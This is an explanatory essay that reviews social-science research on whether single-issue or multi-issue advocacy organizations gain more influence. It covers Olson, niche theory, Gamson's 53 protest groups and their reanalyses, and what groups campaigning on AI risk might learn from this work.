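# Single-issue and multi-issue advocacy organizations, and what AI safety groups can learn from them

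## What counts as a single-issue organization, and what counts as influence

An advocacy organization tries to change or preserve public policy for the sake of a cause. Some work on one issue, as the National Rifle Association does on guns and Mothers Against Drunk Driving does on alcohol and driving. Others, such as the Sierra Club today, work on several. Founders must choose between the two models, and their successors face the choice again whenever members, funders or allies ask them to take up a new issue. Since the 1970s, social scientists have gathered evidence, most of it American, on how these choices turn out. Groups that campaign on the dangers of artificial intelligence now face the same choice.

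### One issue or several

*Advocacy Organizations in the U.S. Political Process* (Andrews and Edwards, 2004) defines advocacy organizations as groups that make public interest claims, for or against social change, that would conflict with other people's interests or values if they succeeded. This definition excludes most interest groups in Washington. The political scientist Jack Walker, whom the paper cites, found that only about 24% of them were citizen groups built around a cause. Most of the others represented businesses, professions, public agencies and nonprofit institutions, so findings about interest groups in general may not hold for advocacy organizations.

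A single-issue organization makes demands in one policy area and takes no position on others. A multi-issue organization makes demands in several. Agenda breadth means how many issues an organization works on and how different they are. An organization widens its agenda by adding issues and narrows it by dropping them.

Whether an organization counts as single-issue depends on how broadly "issue" is defined. *Single-issue politics* (Horowitz 2023) lists the Sierra Club as a single-issue group, alongside the gun and drunk-driving lobbies, because it works on environmental protection. But many researchers sort bills in Congress using topic codes that treat environment, energy and public lands as three separate subjects. A group that divided its time equally among them would count as a three-issue organization under those codes and a single-issue one under Horowitz's classification, and neither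 count would be a mistake.

Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2022), in *Polarizing Pluralism*, do without the yes-or-no label. They gathered the public positions that 4,893 US interest groups took on bills in Congress between 1973 and 2018, sorted the bills by topic, and gave each group a score for each Congress:

D = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Each p is the share of the group's positions that fall on one topic. A group whose positions all concern one topic scores 1, and a group whose positions are split evenly across four topics scores 4. If eight positions in ten concern health and two concern education, the score is 1 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5, which fits a group that works mainly on health. The average score rose substantially over the period, though groups were narrower in the 1980s than in the 1970s.

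The index ignores how different the issues are, so a group split evenly between environment and energy scores 2, the same as a group split evenly between environment and immigration. It also works poorly for groups that do very little, because a group that has taken only one position necessarily counts as single-issue. Crosson and colleagues dropped nearly four-fifths of the 23,820 groups in their data because those groups had taken fewer than five positions. The same problem arises in Scotland, where Halpin and Thomas (2012), in *Evaluating the breadth of policy engagement by organized interests*, tracked over 18,000 organizations through 1,690 government consultations. They recorded some 90,000 acts of participation, or about five per organization in 25 years, so few organizations could look broad, whatever their ambitions.

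### Issues, demands, arguments and allies

People who call an organization "broad" may be referring to the issues it works on, its demands, its public arguments, or its allies. An organization can easily be broad in one of these ways and narrow in another.

Crosson and colleagues imagine a gun owners' organization that comes out against legal abortion to prove its loyalty to a socially conservative party. The organization now works on two largely unrelated issues, but it probably has fewer allies, since legislators in the other party will see less reason to deal with it and gun owners who dislike its stand on abortion may leave.

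A single-issue organization can make few or many demands. The Townsend Plan, an organization of elderly Americans in the 1930s, asked for one main thing, a pension of $200 a month. Extinction Rebellion (XR), a climate protest movement, started with three demands: that governments tell the truth about the climate, that they reach net zero emissions by 2025, and that a citizens' assembly guide their decisions. Its US branch added a fourth, for a transition that put racial and indigenous justice first. This could be seen as a new issue or as a view about how to do climate policy, and activists disagreed enough to split. *XR US National Team's Statement on XR America* (April 2020) told supporters that a splinter group had emailed the branch's entire list of more than 46,000 people without its consent, seeking to "relaunch" the movement without the fourth demand.

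A single-issue organization can make many different arguments for its one demand. A group that only wants a coal plant closed can talk about asthma at one meeting, electricity bills at the next and the climate at a third. It remains a single-issue organization as long as it asks for nothing on hospitals or household budgets. Single-issue organizations have even more freedom in choosing allies. A group that only wants to abolish a sugar tariff might lobby beside candy makers, free-market economists and development charities without taking a side in any of their other disputes.

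Keeping these apart matters because evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. If an experiment found that talking about asthma wins more support for closing coal plants than talking about the climate does, that would give a climate group a reason to change its leaflets, but not to start lobbying on health insurance.

### What researchers measure

The most obvious outcome is policy. *The Question of Interest Group Influence* (Dür and De Bièvre, 2008) treats influence as control over political outcomes: a group has it if it moves the result closer to what it really wanted. The result may be the government's official decision or how officials later carry it out, and a group can win a favorable decision that is then poorly enforced. Andrews and Edwards divide the process more finely, into getting an issue onto the agenda, gaining access to decision-makers, winning favorable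 policies, shaping their implementation, and shifting the long-term priorities of political institutions.

The sociologist William Gamson used an older standard, scoring protest groups on two outcomes, new advantages and acceptance. New advantages are concrete gains for the people a group speaks for. Acceptance means that the group's opponents come to recognize it as a legitimate representative. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) reports that later scholars have largely dropped or modified both. Democratic governments generally recognize the groups that challenge them, so researchers learn little from acceptance. The objection to new advantages is more serious. Gamson tested whether a group had mainly achieved its goals, which works well for a movement with one big goal, such as votes for women or a ban on alcohol, but a group with a far-reaching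 program can fall short of it and still win a great deal.

Gamson's test can favor focused organizations over broad ones. An organization that asks for one law and gets it is a complete success, while one that asks for ten laws of equal value and gets four may count as a failure, even though it achieved four times as much.

Counts of political activity have the opposite bias, toward multi-issue groups. Halpin and Fraussen (2017), in *Conceptualising the policy engagement of interest groups*, distinguish three things that researchers often conflate. Involvement is contact that a group can make whenever it likes, such as sending written comments to an open consultation. Access is contact that somebody in power has to grant, such as a seat on a closed advisory committee. Prominence is the standing of a group that officials take for granted as the voice of a constituency, as when British ministers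 say "the farm lobby" and mean the National Farmers Union. Halpin and Fraussen expect groups with a general remit to be involved in more fields than specialists are, which is nearly true by definition. A tally of submissions therefore favors generalists regardless of what the submissions achieved. Access is better evidence of influence, but a group can get a meeting without changing the law. Halpin and Fraussen argue that influence is best judged one issue at a time, by someone who knows the issue.

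Members and money are easier to count, but they can be very misleading measures of influence. The Townsend Plan gained almost a million members very quickly in 1934, yet it could not present coherent testimony in Congress. According to Amenta and colleagues, the leaders who recruited supporters were often at odds with an understaffed team of lobbyists in Washington. The promise of $200 a month attracted elderly members, but opponents used it against the organization's own bill, which offered much less. Congress never enacted the $200 pension, but legislators endorsed by the organization significantly increased spending on old-age programs. The organization therefore failed to achieve its stated goal but had considerable success in increasing what older Americans received.

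Survival is the remaining measure, and perhaps the weakest. A group must exist to influence anything, but loyal donors can sustain an organization for decades while it changes nothing, and a single-issue organization that fully achieves its goal may have no reason to continue.

### Why the comparison is hard

The number of issues an organization works on may depend on things that also affect its influence, so comparing broad and narrow groups can mislead. Halpin and Binderkrantz's *Explaining breadth of policy engagement* describes the usual view that groups specialize, either to avoid competitors or because they lack the resources to follow many issues. If resources are the reason, groups that prosper will take on more issues, and a survey would find that broad groups are more powerful even if breadth had done nothing for them. Breadth could also look less useful than it is, if groups that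 are losing on their first issue go looking for a second.

Crosson and colleagues also find that groups take positions on a wider range of issues when the parties fight harder over their core issue, which they interpret as a way of showing loyalty to one side. Comparing broad groups with narrow ones is therefore partly a comparison of more partisan fields with less partisan ones. Crosson and colleagues address some of this problem by following each group over time, which removes fixed differences between groups from their statistical models. But the models explain why groups take on more issues, not whether they achieve more as a result.

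Failed groups are also missing from much of the record. Andrews and Edwards complain of a "tyranny of existing data", in which researchers rely on directories and databases that other people compiled for other purposes and that contain little on state and local groups. Most histories of the growth of advocacy use the founding dates of organizations that still exist, so they omit a group that folded after two years. If narrow groups fold more often than broad ones, the survivors will make a narrow focus look safer than it is.

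Studies also concentrate on famous movements. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles from 2001 to 2009, which covered 54 cases of a movement or movement organization. Just over half of the cases came from five of the six movements with the most newspaper coverage in the twentieth century. For labor, Black civil rights and feminism, 3 of 24 analyses found weak influence or none. For all other movements, 13 of 30 did, including one that found negative influence. The results for the three famous movements may not apply to a small new organization.

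Other factors also affect policy. In 47 of the 50 cases where the articles found a positive effect, its size depended on some other circumstance, most often the partisan situation. Dür and De Bièvre add that a group can look powerful because the public already agreed with it, or weak because its opponents lobbied just as hard. Groups also exaggerate their demands to bargain, so the gap between what a group asked for and what it got is a poor measure of its strength. Researchers can address these problems by asking what would have happened without the group. A historian with letters and testimony can attempt this for one law, but it is much harder to do for a thousand groups at once.

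Extinction Rebellion's American split had causes that are hard to separate. Gardner and Müller (2026), in *Transboundary-Spanning in Social Movements*, spent three months observing the movement in the northeastern United States and interviewed 44 US activists. They describe simultaneous disputes over racial justice and the movement's organizational structure, each of which affected the other. Crediting or blaming the fourth demand for what followed would first require separating its effects from those of the dispute over structure. Better evidence comes from comparing groups that used different strategies under the same political conditions, as Amenta and colleagues recommend, or from comparing one organization before and after it changed its agenda.

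### Catastrophic AI risk and nearer AI harms

Advocacy on artificial intelligence starts from two sets of worries. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Nearer AI harms are already present or close: deepfakes, job losses, chatbots that endanger children. Experts are not united behind either set. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but that respondents were divided over whether AI is a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 areas of risk worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the centralization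 of power and by disinformation. Some of these risks could belong to either set, since a cyberattack can be a nuisance or a catastrophe. Still, a group that wants both safety tests for the most powerful models and limits on chatbots for children is making demands in two areas of law, even if they concern one technology.

A group founded on catastrophic risk may add nearer harms to reach members and legislators it could not otherwise reach, since a parent can worry about a child's chatbot without any theory of superintelligence. Some rules, such as liability for developers, might address both kinds of harm. It is unclear how much persuading people need about the larger danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports a survey at a Harvard book talk, notes how little research there is on how audiences with different levels of familiarity respond to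 the arguments. Widening might also answer critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI does today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) judges that criticism largely unsupported, because politicians and technology companies have continued to deal with present harms for electoral and commercial reasons. But if nearer harms already get that much attention, a group that takes them up will be joining others already working on them, and it may give up the one subject on which it had few rivals.

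## Theories of why focus or breadth should help

One reason for a group to stay narrow is that few others work on its subject. Economists, political scientists and sociologists have proposed other reasons to stay narrow and several to broaden, each of which holds only under certain conditions. Many of these theories were first developed to explain companies, trade associations or animal species, so applying them to advocacy groups takes some care.

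### Concentrated interests

The best-known argument for narrowness comes from the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose a tariff would bring five sugar producers $2 million each, and lobbying for it costs $1 million. Any one producer would profit even if it paid for all the lobbying, so the producers organize. The same tariff would cost a million shoppers $10 each. Together they have good reason to fight it, but they don't organize, because no single shopper's contribution would change the result and those who gave nothing would still get the lower price if the tariff were defeated.

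The figures are invented, but the reasoning follows *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965), which used it to explain why American business had so many lobbies. Most industries contain few firms. For example, of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

"Narrow" here means that a few beneficiaries have large stakes, which is different from having few issues. A climate group can have one issue and billions of beneficiaries. Olson's argument supports focusing on few issues only indirectly. If the sugar producers' association took up corporate taxation, its members would share any gain with every other company and would have less reason to pay for the campaign. Olson therefore expected industries to be powerful on matters specific to them, but not on broad national questions. He thought the two organizations representing American business as a whole had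 no disproportionate power compared with the main labor, medical and farm organizations.

Large groups have to organize differently, and among them, organizations that do more than lobby have an advantage. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals and for help with malpractice suits, and Olson considered its political power a by-product of those services. He notes that members who value the services may stay even when they dislike the organization's politics. Offering services can therefore make it safer for an organization to add an issue to its agenda, though it does not itself broaden that agenda.

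He also warned that the theory offers little insight into philanthropic lobbies, whose supporters campaign on behalf of other people. This is a serious limitation, because many advocacy organizations are of this kind. The theory does apply to much of the work on catastrophic AI risk, since everyone would benefit from avoiding extinction whether or not they had contributed. In a footnote on utopian movements, Olson allows that even a member of a large group could rationally contribute if the benefit were close to infinite, because a tiny increase in its probability would outweigh the sacrifice. He was not sure that this was the best way to understand such movements.

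### Issue niches

An issue niche is a policy area in which a group specializes and faces few competitors. The political scientist William Browne used the idea to explain why groups with similar aims often avoid each other's subjects. Gray and Lowery's *The Population Ecology of Interest Representation* developed it with models from biology, in which species that depend on the same food survive by dividing it up. Groups compete in a similar way when they recruit the same people or seek meetings with the same busy legislators. If each group takes a different part of the field, donors can see what each one adds and officials know whom to call.

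Haider-Markel's *Interest Group Survival* (1997) explains when occupying a separate niche should help a group. Groups need potential members, and they need actual or potential government activity that gives those people a reason to join. While potential members are plentiful, groups in separate niches can grow side by side. When potential members run short, the groups have to compete directly, and one group's gain becomes another's loss.

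Haider-Markel tested the idea using the membership of five national gay and lesbian organizations in each of the 50 states. Four of the five had more members in states where the others had more, even after adjusting for the number of same-sex couples, income, education and local policy. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the same pattern would appear if gay men and lesbians in some states were more inclined to join organizations of any kind.

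According to *Life in a Niche* (Gray and Lowery, 1997), crowding also shrinks each group's niche to a smaller part of the resources it could have used on its own, leaving many groups with too little to survive. These groups may have to widen their agendas or merge with similar groups, whereas under niche theory, groups in a less crowded field should stay narrow and separate.

Niche theory explains groups' survival better than their influence. A lobbyist who wants a few lines added to a bill may get them because nobody else is paying attention. But a group may also be alone on its issue because legislators see no reason to act on it, and then the lack of competition helps it very little.

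### Groups that are hard to classify

Sociologists use the term "category spanning" for belonging to several recognized types at once, and they have often found that it reduces an organization's appeal. In an early study, *The Categorical Imperative*, Zuckerman (1999) examined securities analysts, who specialize by industry. A company whose businesses don't match the analysts' divisions gets less coverage from them, and its share price suffers.

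This discount has two explanations, and *Multiple Category Memberships in Markets* (Hsu, Hannan and Koçak, 2009) argues that both apply. The first is that audiences have a template for each type of thing and mark down whatever departs from it, even if the quality is high. The second is that producers who divide their effort among several activities become worse at each one. Niche theorists call this the principle of allocation. Under this principle, an organization has a fixed amount of fitness, so a wider range means weaker performance at each point within it.

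The two explanations imply different remedies. If a civil liberties group took up housing and its supporters were merely confused, it could explain the connection to them. That would not help if its lawyers no longer had time to prepare their free speech cases.

*Conceptual Spaces and the Consequences of Category Spanning* (Kovács and Hannan, 2015) argues that the discount is larger when the categories an organization combines are far apart and have sharp boundaries. An environmental group would therefore risk less by adding energy than by adding immigration. In a comment on the article, Ezra Zuckerman objects that confusion alone may do no harm. He cites a study in which the audience for a service tolerated an unusual combination as long as it raised no doubts about performance.

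Some audiences favor organizations that are hard to classify rather than discounting them. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Pontikes, 2012) followed US software companies from 1990 to 2002 and found that ambiguous labels made them less appealing to customers but more appealing to independent venture capitalists, who saw ambiguity as flexibility. Corporate venture capitalists reacted like customers. A congressional aide who needs an expert quickly probably resembles the customer, while a foundation that hopes to create a new field may resemble the independent investor. If so, the same broad agenda could help a group raise money but hurt its access to legislators.

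### What a wider agenda might bring

The simplest argument for breadth is that issues can share overheads. If two groups each have a budget of $500,000 and spend $200,000 of it on offices, accounts and fundraising, they have $600,000 left between them for advocacy. If they merge and the new organization's overheads stay at $200,000, it has $800,000 left. Reputation can also carry over from one activity to another. Olson observed that some organizations' political work earned goodwill for their businesses.

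The saving shrinks if the two issues need different lawyers, donors and contacts in government. It also comes from merging two groups, not from breadth itself. A group that adds a second issue without raising new money has no duplicate office to close and has less to spend on the first issue.

Breadth can also protect an organization against losing its subject. Suppose each of two issues has a one in five chance of dropping off the political agenda over the next few years. A single-issue organization has a one in five chance of losing its only issue, while an organization that works on both has a 1 in 25 chance of losing both, provided the risks are independent. If the same election result would remove both issues from the agenda, the chance of losing both stays at one in five.

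The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed a general version of this trade-off in 1977. As the encyclopedia article *Organizational ecology* summarizes it, specialists get the most out of their environment but risk it changing, while generalists accept a lower yield in return for security. Yet they found that generalists do not always do better in uncertain conditions. If conditions swing quickly between extremes, a specialist may do better by waiting out the bad periods than by staying prepared for everything.

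Finally, a wider group may find recruits in other movements. Heaney and Rojas (2014) argue in *Hybrid activism* that hybrid organizations can overcome the difficulty movement organizations have in mobilizing supporters of allied movements. A hybrid organization has an identity that joins two movements, such as a group of veterans who oppose a war. It can appeal to people who already attend meetings and marches for one cause and give them a reason, based on their identity, to turn out for another.

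Goss and Heaney (2010), in *Organizing Women as Women*, credit hybridity with the success of the Million Mom March, which favored gun control, and Code Pink, which opposed the war in Iraq. Both mobilized women at a time when other women's groups were struggling to keep up their numbers. But the Million Mom March combined two identities, not two policy agendas, so its success is a reason to think about whom a group appeals to, and only indirectly a reason to add issues. Adding an issue can also drive people away, as in the hypothetical case of gun owners who leave when their organization takes a stand on abortion. Adding issues helps recruitment only if more people join than leave, or if the new members do more than those who left.

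### Dividing a budget

Whether focus or breadth does more good can depend on the returns to effort. For example, a group might have a budget of 1 to spend on two equally valuable issues. If spending x on an issue produces x² of benefit, putting everything into one issue yields 1, while splitting the budget evenly yields 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If spending x produces √x of benefit, concentrating still yields 1, but an even split yields about 1.41. If it produces x, both plans yield 1.

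Lobbying probably has elements of both curves. A lobbyist who spends one day a month on a subject may achieve almost nothing, because they will struggle to learn the details of the bills or win the trust of the staff who write them. This resembles x². Once a group has a good team, a tenth lobbyist will mostly visit offices that the other nine already know, which resembles the square root. The result would be an S-shaped curve, with marginal returns that first rise and then fall.

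One such curve is x²/(1 + x²). With a budget of 1, concentrating on one issue yields 0.5 and splitting the budget evenly between two yields 0.4. With a budget of 2, concentrating yields 0.8 and splitting yields 1. Splitting becomes better above a budget of about 1.41. That number is only illustrative, but it is plausible that a small organization should focus and a large one can take on more issues.

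Opponents' spending also affects whether a group does better by concentrating or splitting its budget. Suppose the bigger spender always wins and the group has a budget of 1. If the other side spends 0.6 on each of two issues, the group can win one by concentrating its budget but neither by splitting it evenly. If the other side spends only 0.4 on each, the group can win both with an even split.

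The amount other groups have already spent on an issue also matters. Suppose returns follow the square root of total spending and other groups have already spent 1 on an issue. Another 0.1 adds about 0.05 of benefit there, but about 0.32 on an untouched issue. If returns instead follow the square of spending, the same 0.1 does 21 times as much good on the crowded issue. An untouched issue is therefore attractive when early efforts bring results, but a poor choice when nothing happens until many groups work on it together.

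### A model in which groups dislike their niches

*A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, presents a model in which groups end up specializing even though it makes them work harder. Most niche theorists assume instead that groups specialize because it makes their work easier.

A decision-maker has to choose how strict a policy should be, such as the level of a carbon tax. The right level depends on several independent facts, for example whether climate damage is severe and whether the economic costs of acting are low:

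θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α_Nθ_N

Each θᵢ is 1 if the fact favors strictness and 0 if it doesn't, and each has the same probability p of being 1. The weights α reflect how much each fact matters. The decision-maker chooses the expected value of θ. "Progressive" groups want the highest possible level and "conservative" groups want the lowest, whatever the truth. The number of groups doesn't exceed the number of facts.

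Each group has a limited capacity for research, which it can divide among the facts or keep for other purposes. Its effort on a fact equals the probability that it discovers the truth about that fact. The decision-maker cannot see a group's effort and sees only the findings the group reveals. Groups can hide evidence but cannot fake it, so progressive groups reveal only evidence for strictness and conservative groups reveal only evidence against it.

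When only one group researches a question, its silence is therefore evidence against its position. Suppose p, the probability of severe climate damage, is 0.5, and the decision-maker expects only one progressive group to research the damage, with an effort of 0.6. If the damage is severe, the group will be silent 40% of the time. If it isn't, the group will always be silent. After hearing nothing, the decision-maker lowers the probability of severe damage from 0.5 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 1), or about 0.29. If a conservative group researches the same question with equal effort, silence from both is equally likely whether or not the damage is severe, so the probability stays at 0.5. The progressive group then loses less by having nothing to report, so it has less reason to do the research.

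Lefebvre and Martimort prove that, barring exact ties, each group puts all its research effort into one fact. When the facts matter about equally, there is an equilibrium in which every group picks a different one. But each group would prefer the others to research the same fact it does, because sharing a fact reduces the pressure on each of them. Each would like even more to commit to doing no research. Research always uses up resources, and it cannot shift the decision in a group's favor on average because the decision-maker already allows for what groups hide. The groups cannot make that commitment credible, because a group that nobody expected to investigate would gain by doing so in secret.

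The paper does not show that single-issue organizations work harder than multi-issue ones. Its niches are kinds of evidence about a single decision, so an environmental group that studied both climate damage and energy prices would be leaving its niche without adding an issue. The finding that groups concentrate also depends on the model's assumption of constant returns. Each additional unit of effort on a fact is as likely to uncover it as the last, so a slight difference in value is enough to make a group put all its effort into one fact. Groups whose research brings diminishing returns might do better to spread their effort.

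### Predictions that evidence can test

On policy, the S-shaped curve predicts that focus will help small organizations and breadth will help large ones. A study that combined small and large organizations might find no effect of breadth, even if breadth mattered a great deal to both. Olson's argument predicts that narrow groups will do best where their supporters have large personal stakes and their opponents have small ones, and that they will have no comparable advantage on questions that affect everyone. The Toulouse model predicts that groups that officials regard as the only source of some kind of evidence will spend more on research than other groups with similar resources.

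The theories conflict on which groups should survive longer. If niche theory is right, specialists should outlast generalists as a field becomes crowded, at least until the niches become too small. The insurance argument implies that generalists should outlast specialists when the public loses interest in an issue. To test these predictions, researchers need to know how many issues each group worked on and what was happening in the field when it closed.

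The category-spanning discount implies that a group will lose more support by adding a distant issue than by adding a related one. The theory of hybrid organizations implies that its new supporters will come from the movement associated with the added issue. Total membership might not show either effect, because a group of 10,000 that lost 3,000 members after widening its agenda could also gain 3,000 new ones.

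## Statistical comparisons of protest groups

The best-known study of which kinds of protest group succeed is William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). Gamson studied 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945 and found that groups with demands on one issue were more successful than those with demands on several. Other sociologists have since reanalyzed his data, and some have asked whether focusing on a single issue also helps groups survive and recruit.

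### Gamson's 53 groups

Gamson argued against pluralism, an influential theory that the American political system was open to new groups and rewarded moderation. To avoid testing it only on famous movements, he compiled a list of several hundred groups from works of history and sampled from it at random. He called them "challenging groups", meaning outsiders that tried to mobilize a constituency and win something from an opponent. Many were trade unions.

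Gamson scored each group on whether it won acceptance and whether it won new advantages during the challenge or its aftermath. Combining the scores gives four possible outcomes: both, neither, acceptance alone, or new advantages alone. A union, for example, might win recognition without higher pay. But Giugni (1998) points out in *Was It Worth the Effort?* that Gamson hardly used these combinations and mostly analyzed the two scores separately.

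Like single-issue groups, groups that offered selective incentives succeeded more often. These are benefits reserved for participants, such as the American Medical Association's services to doctors. Successful groups also tended to be bureaucratic, centralized and free of factions. Groups that used violence did better than those that suffered it without using it.

A sample of 53 groups is very small for so many findings. If it had split evenly between single-issue and multi-issue groups, and each group had a 50% chance of success whatever its agenda, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 27 percentage points between their success rates about one time in twenty. Gamson also examined each feature in a separate table. If single-issue groups were more centralized, for example, readers could not tell from his tables whether focus or centralization had helped them.

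*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni 1994) reports that critics also objected to the many trade unions in the sample. A union usually faces an employer who can grant both recognition and higher pay, and its members have large personal stakes in the result. Olson would expect such a group to do well, however many issues it had. If unions made up a larger share of Gamson's single-issue groups than of his multi-issue groups, they could account for part of the difference. Another critic, Morris Zelditch, noted that one group's success may depend on another's. If a strike at one mine persuades the owner of the next mine to settle, a researcher who counts two separate successes overstates the evidence.

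Gamson's definition of success can favor single-issue groups. The single-issue groups in his sample may also have chosen more popular causes, which could help explain their results. Paul Burstein, whom Giugni cites, traced American laws against job discrimination to changes in public opinion. In Burstein's account, the civil rights and women's movements crystallized these changes and politicians turned them into policy. Gamson could not adjust for public opinion in most of his cases, because regular polling in the United States only began in the 1930s.

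In *Three Perspectives on Three Books* (Williams, Gamson and Tilly, 1981), Gamson wrote that criticism had bothered him less than the "uncritical simplification" with which other scholars used his arguments. He was thinking mainly of his findings on violence. Fewer than 30% of his groups, so 15 at most, had been in violent clashes, and those that fought back succeeded only slightly more often than average. He refused to conclude that violence works, partly because the sample was so small. The single-issue finding comes from the same sample and deserves similar caution.

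### The reanalyses

Gamson published his full dataset with the book, which allowed other researchers to test his conclusions with better methods. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, used multivariate methods, which estimate the contribution of each feature while holding the others constant. According to Giugni, they found five features that went with success, here in order of importance:

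1. goals that did not involve displacing an opponent
2. the number of alliances
3. the absence of factions
4. specific and limited goals
5. willingness to use sanctions

Steedly and Foley report that protest groups which threatened to displace established groups, by replacing or destroying them, usually failed. An employer can grant a union higher wages and stay in business, but a revolutionary party that wants to abolish private employers cannot expect any of them to agree. Steedly and Foley also report that groups with many strong alliances did better than those fighting alone.

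Specific and limited goals rank only fourth, and they are not the same as a single issue. The ranking may still understate the importance of agenda breadth, because a wider agenda can affect the features ranked above it. Extinction Rebellion's American branch, for example, split partly over a fourth demand. If added demands often split groups, a comparison that holds factions constant leaves out some of the damage that a wider agenda does. The effect on alliances could go either way, because a group that takes up a second issue may gain new allies and lose old ones who disagree with its position.

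Steedly and Foley's models explained most of the variation in how successful the groups were, but a model with enough variables can fit 53 cases quite well by chance. The result would be more convincing if the models also correctly predicted the outcomes of groups outside the sample.

Two later reanalyses also supported Gamson's emphasis on what groups do rather than what happens around them. John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross (1981) compared three possible sources of success: the protest group itself, third parties, and the wider situation. They found that the group's own characteristics mattered most, especially its beliefs and goals. In 1992 Scott Frey and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gamson's original data and two corrected versions. They looked only at new advantages, and found that groups did better if they avoided factions and did not try to displace anyone. In Giugni's accounts,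 neither paper reports a separate benefit from having a single issue.

The most serious challenge came from Jack Goldstone, whose 1980 reanalysis found that a group's organization and tactics had no effect on its success. Goldstone used a stochastic model, which treats success as an event that has some chance of happening at any time, and found that neither factor affected when groups succeeded. He argued that broad national crises were crucial instead. Gamson had also found that political crises seemed to affect outcomes, but had given them much less weight.

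An example with invented numbers shows how much crises could matter. Suppose a group has a 2% chance of success in an ordinary year and a 20% chance in a crisis year. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten ordinary years is about 18%. If three of the ten are crisis years, the chance rises to about 56%. A historian comparing a group that had no crisis years with one that had three might credit the second with a better strategy, even though the groups differed only in when they were active.

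The argument between Gamson and Goldstone was never fully settled. One of the datasets Frey and colleagues tested included Goldstone's suggested changes, and they still concluded that factions and displacement goals mattered. But they also called for a model that combined strategy with outside constraints. Evidence from strikes favors Gamson's side. According to Giugni, David Snyder and William Kelly studied Italian strikes between 1878 and 1903 and found that the characteristics of individual strikes, including whether strikers made demands on several issues, explained outcomes better than the surrounding context did.

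Even if Goldstone was right about organization and tactics, the number of issues might still matter, because it describes a group's goals rather than how the group pursues them. His result therefore does not directly contradict the single-issue finding, but it casts doubt on the kind of tables that finding was based on.

### A single issue or a modest demand?

Gamson's book has a chapter titled "The Strategy of Thinking Small". A group can think small by limiting itself to a few issues or by making modest demands, and it can do one without the other. American abolitionists before the Civil War had a single issue, but their success would destroy the slaveholders' main form of wealth. A union that wanted shorter hours, safer machines and a pay rise had more demands, but an employer could grant them all and stay in business.

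If multi-issue groups were more likely to try to displace their opponents, the number of issues could seem to affect success even if it had no effect. Suppose that, regardless of how many issues they have, 70% of groups that don't seek displacement succeed and 10% of groups that do seek it succeed. Suppose also that 20% of single-issue groups and 60% of multi-issue groups seek displacement. Then 58% of single-issue groups would succeed, compared with 34% of multi-issue groups. The gap of 24 percentage points would be due entirely to displacement.

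Steedly and Foley's ranking makes this explanation plausible, since displacement came first even after they adjusted for other features. Their fourth item does not isolate the number of issues either. "Limited" could mean few demands or small ones, and "specific" means something else. A demand for justice for farmworkers covers one group of people but is hard to satisfy, because nobody can say exactly when an employer has met it. A demand for toilets and drinking water in every field is much easier to check. In a study of the American urban riots of the 1960s, James Button also concluded that violence was more likely to bring change when demands were relatively limited, specific and clear. Giugni cites this as one of five conditions, and it too combines several ways in which demands can be modest.

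A broad organization can also run a narrow campaign. In 1995 Shell announced plans to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace, which campaigns on many environmental issues, called for a boycott. Many drivers, especially in Germany, avoided Shell's filling stations, and within weeks the company abandoned the plan. Giugni warns that a third party, such as a politician, could have influenced the decision. The boycott made a single demand, which Shell could meet without leaving the oil business, and Greenpeace did not have to drop its other issues to make it. Whether a study would count this as a multi-issue or a single-issue victory depends on whether it classifies organizations by their full agendas or classifies individual campaigns.

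If success comes from modest demands, a group that wants to shut down an entire industry will gain little by dropping its other issues. A group with modest aims could add another modest demand without much harm to its chances, provided it has the staff. But if the number of issues matters in itself, both groups should be reluctant to add issues. The evidence on displacement is stronger than the evidence on single issues, so a group that uses Gamson's data as a guide should probably worry more about what it is asking its opponents to give up than about how many issues it takes on.

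### Survival

Agenda breadth could also affect policy by influencing whether a group survives until an opportunity arises. If Goldstone was right about crises, a group that closed in 1928 missed the opportunities the Great Depression created, however good its strategy was. Sociologists have reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether narrow groups last longer.

In *The Risk of Occupying a Broad Niche for Environmental Social Movement Organizations*, Olzak and Johnson (2018) followed environmental groups over time and found that groups that spanned several distant issues were significantly more likely to disband than more specialized ones. Drawing on the theory of category spanning, they argue that a group with a distinct niche conveys its purpose more effectively. Larger and more complex organizations benefited from economies of scale, while younger, less established ones were more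 likely to close.

The effect of size makes the finding about breadth more persuasive. Large organizations can work on more issues and are also less likely to close, so a simple comparison would tend to make breadth look safer than it is. Even so, the groups with distant issues were more likely to close.

Soule and King (2008), in *Competition and resource partitioning in three social movement industries*, found that groups with more specialized goals or tactics were more likely to disappear, except when a few organizations dominated the movement. They studied groups in the peace, women's and environmental movements that were active in New York State, using protests that the New York Times reported between 1960 and 1986.

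The exception fits resource partitioning theory, which researchers developed by studying businesses. In the American beer industry, a few large brewers competed for the mass market, which left room for small breweries with unusual products. In a movement, large general organizations might similarly compete for the typical supporter and leave people with more specific concerns to specialists. When no organization dominates, many mid-sized groups may already cover those concerns, leaving less of a niche for a specialist.

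Soule and King measured dominance with a Herfindahl index:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one organization's share of the movement's activity. If ten groups have equal shares, H is 0.1. If one group has 70% and six others have 5% each, H is about 0.51. H is the inverse of the agenda breadth measure that Crosson and colleagues used, applied to the groups in a movement instead of the issues on one group's agenda.

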